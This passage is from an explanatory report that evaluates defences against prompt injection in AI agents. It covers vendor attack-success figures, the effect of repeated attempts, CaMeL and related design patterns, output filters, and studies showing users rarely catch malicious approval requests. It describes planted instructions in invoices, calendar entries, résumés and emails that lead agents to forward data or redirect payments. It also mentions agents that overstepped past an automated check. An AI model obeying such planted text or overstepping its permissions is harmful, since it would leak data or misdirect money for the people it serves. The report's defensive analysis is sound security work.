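The researchers then wrote attacks with knowledge of the complete stack. Both the four-defence stack and the pair in the second row had an attack success rate of 8.0% against these attacks, although the four-defence stack, which shares no component with the pair, had made the agent nearly useless. The pair's good result may be due more to the limit on tools than to the delimiters, since an agent can't use a tool it doesn't have.

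Stacked defences can work if somebody checks the connections between them. Chen and colleagues turned their repairs into rules and gave them to a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra, which applied them to six stacks that had not been used to write the rules. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 85.4% to 100%, and no attack in the test succeeded. A developer without such an agent can get some of the benefit by running the application's normal tasks after adding each defence.

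### The rates that model vendors publish

Vendors report their own tests in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, covers injection in unusual detail. It includes results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking models. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models and applied them to 37 scenarios. An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 6.5% for the earlier Fable 5 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the other vendors' models. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

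Gray Swan ran these tests, but the comparison appears in a document by Anthropic, one of the developers compared. It also uses fixed attacks. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because models tend to do worse on attacks written for them. A low attack success rate may therefore partly reflect that nobody had yet tried hard to attack that model.

The other tests in the card give the attacker more opportunity and show the effect of Anthropic's probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

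| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
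| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%, 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

For browsing, the safeguards include a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios, and a better attacker raised the attack success rate from 9% to 57%. Both figures depend on more than the model. The coding attackers had practised on the test scenarios, which a stranger emailing an unfamiliar company can't do, and Anthropic calls the setup deliberately permissive. In another respect the setup was easier on the model, because Gray Swan had trained the earlier attacker against older Claude models and did not adjust it for Fable 5.1.

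Moreover, the model under attack was often an older one, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when one of Anthropic's classifiers for cyber or biological risks blocks a request. In the first coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, or in the 2,826 it answered in the test with the stronger attacker. These results are encouraging, but the classifiers determined which requests reached Fable 5.1, so the two models did not receive the same mix. A developer who picks a model for its resistance to injection also needs to know which model will answer when a classifier blocks a request.

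Results from different cards are hard to compare. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks in a restricted coding environment failed on all 200 attempts. In September, Opus 4.8 failed to resist attacks in coding at a rate near 10%. The attackers and scenarios had changed, so this doesn't mean that the model got worse, but the earlier result would have been a poor guide for planning. The September figures are also becoming dated, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the next version's November card, which has its own section on injection.

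OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. To use that comparison, a developer would also need the failure rate and the number of attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the attack came directly through chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content. Screening only the typed prompt would therefore add protection where that model was already stronger.

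### One per cent, many times over

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, each one fails with probability 1 − p and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over ten attempts and about 63% over 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so a tenfold improvement in the model may only force an attacker to send ten times as many.

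Published tests that give both the rate per attempt and the share of scenarios breached show how well the formula works.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1, browsing without safeguards | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |
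| Fable 5.1, coding with probes, earlier attacker | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The last row uses VentureBeat's figures, and the others use figures from Anthropic's card. The 0.07% in the first row is five successes in 7,124 runs, which the card rounds to 0.1%. The formula matches the test results when successes are very rare and there are few attempts. Otherwise it predicts too many breaches, in two cases more than twice as many as the tests found.

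The formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. An average success rate of 1% could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance in every scenario. It could also mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest, in which case 100 attempts breach 1% of scenarios, the same as one attempt. Real tests fall between these extremes. In the computer-use test, all five successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 were in the same scenario out of 14. For any mixture of scenarios, applying the formula to the average rate gives an upper limit, as long as the chance of success in each scenario stays the same from one attempt to the next.

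A determined attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance of succeeding on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so a formula that uses the first-attempt rate will predict too few breaches. The attacking models in these tests improved this way during training. But repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice. A company that finds one planted invoice can block the sender and search for similar messages, which lowers the chance that later attempts will succeed. This only works if the application keeps a record of what its model read.

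The formula also has a different meaning when one message goes to many people. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the average chance of success is 1%, the expected number of compromised inboxes is ten, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all thousand people use the same assistant with the same settings, their assistants will tend to fail together. The attacker might compromise no inboxes in 99 campaigns and all thousand in the next, rather than about ten each time. A company that uses one assistant for all its staff should plan for many inboxes being compromised at once.

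A detector is also less useful against an attacker who can keep trying than against one who gets a single attempt. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters. But with 200 attempts available, the attacker still got through in 36 of 40 scenarios, two fewer than without the probes.

### Where they are worth using

Most developers can add these defences easily. Delimiters take a few lines of code, a detector takes one more model call for each piece of outside text, and a well-trained model needs no extra work once the developer has put outside text in the right role. These defences can also respond to meaning, so they have a chance of catching a politely worded request in visible English. They are also improving, as the results for SecOPD and successive Claude models show. For an assistant that summarises public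 web pages, a failure rate below 1% may be low enough, because a failure usually results in only a bad summary.

The accounts department's mail assistant is in a different position because its attackers can write as often as they like and may know which product the company uses, and forwarded correspondence can't be called back. A detector in front of the model helps less than its own score suggests if the same wording can fool both the detector and the model, as happened with Attention Tracker. Anthropic's pairing of probes on incoming text with a classifier on outgoing tool calls is a sensible response because the two examine different things. No attack beat the pair in 1,100 browsing attempts on Fable 5.1, but those attacks were written against an older model, and the classifier is also a model that an attacker can study.

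A developer can still use the published rates to choose between vendors if the tests used the same attacker and allowed the same number of attempts. The rates are less useful for deciding whether the assistant should have a send tool. For that, it would be better to follow David C's advice to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage.

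## Tests of defences outside the model: permissions, fixed checks and user approval

An injection that fools the model must still trigger a harmful action before anyone loses money or data, and developers can restrict those actions with ordinary software. An old rule for doing this is least privilege, giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. For example, a mail assistant that summarises invoices only needs to read one mailbox. If it can't send mail or open the payroll folder, an attacker who takes control of it can't use it to do those things.

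This works best for narrow jobs. A general assistant may need a dozen tools over a week, even though each request needs only two or three. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) covers 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. According to a summary by Salerno, Gao and colleagues, the commercial agents often left users to choose between approving many actions by hand and letting a model decide, with limited control either way.

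Permissions also can't distinguish a legitimate use of a tool from a malicious one. An assistant that pays bills needs its payment tool, which an invoice fraudster also wants to use. To prevent that misuse, the developer has to control how outside text can affect the tool's use.

### Six ways to arrange an agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection, so each design limits what the agent can do.

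| Pattern | What it prevents | What an injection can still do | What the application can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Outside text reaching the model through tools | Nothing by that route | Read a result and respond to it |
| Plan-then-execute: the agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Extra or different tool calls | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email | Add a step because of something it has read |
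| Map-reduce: a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | One document affecting how the agent handles the others | Falsify the answer about its own document | Use details that don't fit the answer format |
| Dual LLM: one model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | Outside text reaching the model that has the tools | Falsify a value that the reading model extracts | Let the planning model adapt to what the text says |
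| Code-then-execute: the planning model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Steps that the program does not contain | Falsify values that the program uses | Handle a situation the program did not anticipate |
| Context-minimisation: the application deletes the user's message after turning it into a query | The user's wording affecting the final reply | Act through the retrieved results | Refer back to details of the original request |

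The last pattern mostly addresses direct injection, along with instructions that users unknowingly paste in. The other five are more relevant to planted text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate plan-then-execute with an assistant sending today's schedule to the user's boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to reading today's entries and then emailing them to the boss's address. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry can't add another step or change the recipient, but can still rewrite the schedule the boss receives.

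In one map-reduce example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among a set of files and email them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no when asked whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, which a convincing fake invoice would also achieve, but can't make the agent open other files or send them to a stranger.

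These protections come from how the software is built, so they don't depend on how persuasive the injected text is. Repeated attempts don't bring an attacker any closer to adding a step to a fixed plan. But a false value in a permitted step, such as the wrong bank account number in a payment, can be just as damaging.

### CaMeL, step by step

In April 2023, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed separating the model that acts from the model that reads. Two years later, Google DeepMind researchers found a weakness in this pattern and built CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to fix it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the weakness with an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document at the address given in the meeting notes. The model that reads has no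 tools, but it extracts the address. An instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the model that acts will then send the document there.

CaMeL handles a request to email Bob a reminder, using an address from the user's last email, as follows.

1. The planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language: get the last email, find Bob's address in it, send the reminder.
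2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model never receives the email.
3. The reading model gets the email and must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an untrusted email, so it gets an untrusted tag, and so does anything the program later derives from it.
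5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, which is a fixed rule about tags. The rule here might allow a message to a known address and require the user's approval for any other.

The fifth step closes the gap in the earlier design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms this with computer-checked proofs about small example agents. Without tags, the reading model can copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. Adding tags blocks the send call, whatever the reading model returns. The proofs also show that refused requests may reveal the notes to an attacker who can see their full text, so an error message should name only the refused tool.

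CaMeL's protection therefore depends on the quality of its security policies, which someone has to write. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires end users to think about such policies.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models in October 2026. One of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL. They adapted AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated accounts, so that a coordinating agent passed work to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks on each model. They turned off CaMeL's policies, so the test measured only the protection that comes from fixing the program in advance.

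| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the remaining successful attacks happened where one agent handed work to another. The coordinating agent put text from a web page or database into the sentence it gave the next agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's instruction. A similar problem arises when a user pastes in an attacker's text. Peters-Gill and colleagues then passed instructions and data between agents separately, and no attack succeeded after that.

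On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because CaMeL fixes the program before the data arrives. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already included that step.

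In this benchmark, CaMeL makes GPT-5.5 less useful without making it safer, because none of the attacks worked even without CaMeL. CaMeL could still protect against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain, including ones adapted to the model. Developers have to decide how much usefulness to give up for that protection, and the answer will differ between a travel planner and a payment system.

Other teams measured larger losses in usefulness. In an adapted run reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let a few attacks through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compares CaMeL with its policies on and off. CaMeL blocked every attack with the policies on, but its usefulness fell drastically. When they were off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded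 against one model. The near-zero rates in the table are probably due in part to AgentDojo's choice of attacks. Its standard attacks mostly try to add actions, which a fixed program blocks even without policies. A developer who left out the policies could therefore do well on that benchmark and still be exposed to attacks that falsify data.

CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with CaMeL, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

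### Successors and deployment

Several 2026 projects try to reduce these costs or extend the design. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the program before it runs, so that a plan that breaks a rule fails before the agent has spent any time on it. Their system turns the program into a map of every path it could take and tests each path against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. One rule for payments is

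AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point on every path", ⇒ means "implies", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". "Tainted" describes a value that comes from untrusted text. The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source. If a plan breaks the rule, the checker returns an example of a path that breaks it, and the planning model can try to repair the plan. The method treats loops conservatively, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

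*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. This is harder because the screen is untrusted, and an advertisement can imitate a button the agent plans to press. With all the added checks, the agent used 6.57 times as many tokens as an undefended one, and some of these imitations still succeeded.

There is little evidence that companies use CaMeL in products. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an undated article by the security company Sophos, says no production-grade implementation exists. Developers can build the simpler patterns themselves, though. Some teams in earlier interviews had already restricted their agents to fixed workflows or read-only access for other reasons.

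### An assistant that reads invoices and pays them

If the accounts department wants its mail assistant to pay invoices as well as summarise them, a developer could combine a fixed program with the company's own records.

1. The clerk asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices. The planning model writes its program from that request alone, before any email enters its context.
2. The program fetches the messages. A reading model without tools receives one message at a time and fills in three fields: the purchase order number, the invoice number and the amount. Ordinary code rejects anything in the wrong format.
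3. The program looks up the order in the company's purchasing records and takes the supplier's bank account from there. It ignores any account number in the email.
4. It compares the invoice amount with the amount on the order, and the invoice number with past payments.
5. If everything agrees, it pays the amount on the order. Otherwise it puts the invoice in a queue for the clerk.

A hidden instruction to forward the correspondence now has no effect, because the program has no step that sends mail. A false bank account number also has no effect. The $88,000 invoices that Sublime Security found in October 2026 would have gone to the queue because they had no matching order.

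This design also satisfies the CaMeLoT rule, because the recipient and the amount both come from the company's records. If the program paid whatever amount the reading model found in the email, the rule would block every payment. A developer who applied such a rule without changing the source of the data might conclude that secure payment is impossible, when the problem is that the program takes the amount from the invoice even though the company already has it on record.

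The assistant loses some abilities. Electricity bills and legal fees often have no purchase order, so the clerk must handle them. If a supplier writes that it has delivered half the goods and expects half the money, the three fields cannot hold that explanation, and the mismatch sends the invoice to the queue. A strict design may therefore save the clerk much less work than a demonstration of an unrestricted agent suggests.

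Some fraud also remains possible. Anyone who can change a supplier's bank details in the purchasing records can redirect a payment that passes every check, so the assistant should not have permission to edit those records. An attacker who knows the number of an open order could trigger an early payment, but the money would go to the real supplier.

The records matter most when the clerk asks the assistant to pay the bill in an attached file. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that CaMeL's designers don't count attacks through this kind of request among those their system is meant to stop, and that several similar systems fail on the same case. The clerk has asked for whatever the document specifies, so tracking where the account number came from can't show whether it is correct.

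### A fixed check on what comes out

A developer can inspect an agent's output with fixed rules instead of restricting how the agent works. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026), from the security company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, tested this approach. The researchers put three secrets, including an authentication token, in a chatbot's system prompt. A second model tried to extract them by sending the chatbot ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, learning from the replies. It made more than 20,000 attempts across nine configurations of the chatbot.

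Deep and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 1. Each secret in the reply counted for 0.3, and the bot's name and passages copied from its instructions made up the rest. They recorded when a reply first scored at least 0.9.

| Defence | Round in which a reply first scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's message with fixed patterns and a model | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
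| Delimiters around the user's message | 84 |
| Telling the model to rank the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Never, in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | Never, in 500 rounds |

The output filter blocked any reply that contained text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks across repeated runs, with and without the other defences. They also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000, but the number of leaks is zero either way.

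That zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the filter and the scoring both searched replies for exact matches with the system prompt. A reply that got past the filter was therefore very unlikely to be counted as a leak. If the chatbot had reworded its instructions or spelled out a secret with spaces between the letters, the filter would have let the reply through and the test would have recorded a success for the defence. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss such leaks. The paper also includes no test of how often the filter would block a legitimate reply.

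One result in the paper is more favourable to the other defences than its conclusion that every defence relying on the model failed. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.1. A single secret would have scored 0.3, so none of those attacks extracted a secret in its exact form.

Swept AI sells tools for testing AI systems, and the paper recommends keeping sensitive applications away from the public until "tools like Swept AI" have verified their defences. Its simplest and most useful advice is to keep passwords and tokens out of the prompt. If the application's code holds the token and uses it to call a service, no message to the model can extract it.

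### How far the result applies to planted instructions

All the attacks in the Swept AI test were direct. The attacker typed into the chat, read each reply and tried again. Someone who plants an instruction in an invoice usually gets no reply to learn from, so in that respect the test was harder for the defences than most indirect attacks would be.

Filtering the output was easier here than it would be in a mail assistant, though, because the text to look for was known exactly. A company's correspondence contains thousands of sensitive facts, and nobody can list every sentence that must not be sent outside the company. A filter on the reply to the user would also miss the main danger, which is that an agent can send data out through a tool call while showing the user an ordinary summary.

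Developers can still apply the principle of checking the model's output with code whose rules the injected text can't change. This check is strongest where the developer can list what is allowed. For example, a program can compare every tool call with a maximum payment amount and short lists of approved payees and link domains, but it can't check whether a summary is true in the same way.

A fixed check can also reliably enforce the wrong rule, as a ban on outside addresses would have done with the October invoice emails. Attackers can get around a rule, as EchoLeak did with Microsoft's removal of links, so developers should test these rules, as they would a detector, with attacks written against them.

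### How often people approve

CaMeL and the invoice assistant pass doubtful cases to a person, and many agents ask the user before every important action. These checks help only if the person reads the request and can tell from it whether something is wrong.

The best figures on user approval come from one coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. Most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless and deserve approval, so neither figure proves that users are careless. The figures also can't show how people respond to a browser or mail agent, which asks them to approve different actions and perhaps asks less often.

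To find out whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic used the results to promote a feature that replaces most approvals with an automated check. Still, refusals were so few, and fell so steeply over a session, that ordinary users would have to behave very differently for approval to be a dependable defence.

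Users describe something similar. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent. These figures are self-reported, so the share who actually read requests carefully is probably below 47.7%.

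But in the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. This extra scrutiny is sensible, but it gives little protection against invoice fraud in which the agent asks to make an ordinary-looking payment as part of a task the user assigned.

### Whether people notice that something is wrong

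Unlike an approval request, a false summary doesn't tell the user that there is a decision to make. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) secretly compromised agents and observed 303 people using them. The nine scenarios included a recruitment agent that followed a hidden note in a résumé and a mail agent that a malicious email had hijacked. Participants had an ordinary goal, such as choosing the best candidate, and were not told to look for an attack. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could perceive AI risks.

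Expertise gave little protection, and people with technical backgrounds were more susceptible in some scenarios. Li and colleagues attribute this to specialised knowledge, which led these people to trust the agent's process over its content. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent, perhaps because they made it look transparent. The warnings that worked interrupted the user and made the facts easy to check.

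A smaller study, *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026), found much the same with program code. The researchers altered ChatGPT's answers so that the code contained security flaws. Seven of eight participants missed the flaws in one version of the experiment, as did ten of 13 in the other. Most participants were graduate students with security training. The attack came through a compromised account or a malicious browser extension, not through planted content, but the participants faced the same problem as the clerk with a false summary. The output looked normal, and they could find the fault only by redoing part of the work they had given to the AI system.

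### Clearer requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used 80 volunteers to test the common explanation that people approve bad requests because the requests are badly designed. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. An injected instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks normal, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

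Each participant saw one of four kinds of request and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
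| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information was clearly associated with fewer mistakes. It is less certain that the added sentence helped. After adjustment, the sentence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

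Even with the best approval request, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. The conditions were favourable, since half the actions they reviewed were unsafe and each participant made only 12 decisions. A clerk might see one fraudulent payment in several thousand, after months of approving genuine ones. Anthropic's testers, who saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary requests, did much worse than the participants who got only a short description.

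The facts in the approval request also have to come from a source other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues took the action, file and recipient from a separate record of what the agent had done, because a compromised model can describe its own actions falsely. For the invoice assistant, the screen should show the account number that the payment system will use and whether it differs from the one on file, rather than a summary of the email, which would only repeat the attacker's claims.

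### Fewer requests

Asking users for approval less often could help more than wording the requests better, since users pay less attention with each request. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently think about the plans, but they may reject one because they dislike the proposed software rather than because they noticed a danger.

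One way to reduce the number of decisions users face is to let them set standing rules. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer. Given the choice, participants set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decisions to them. For a payment assistant, it would probably be better for the developer to supply the rules, since the developer knows what the tools can do and has time to test them.

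Developers can also give most decisions to a classifier. In Anthropic's study, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the text the agent has read, so an instruction planted in a web page can't reach it directly. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. Anthropic warned against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

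The remaining option is to ask the user only about actions that nobody can undo. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing users more clearly which actions can be undone. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because users may only be approving out of fatigue. The invoice assistant could read, summarise and draft replies without asking. It could also pay a known supplier the amount on an existing order, because the fixed checks have compared the details with records that an outsider can't edit. It would ask about a new supplier, a changed bank account or an amount that doesn't match. If the company receives 200 invoices a week and ten fail a check, the clerk gets ten questions instead of 200.

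With only ten, the clerk has time for checks that no approval screen provides, such as calling the supplier on the number already on file. That call can catch a false account number even when the email, the summary and the invoice all show the same number.
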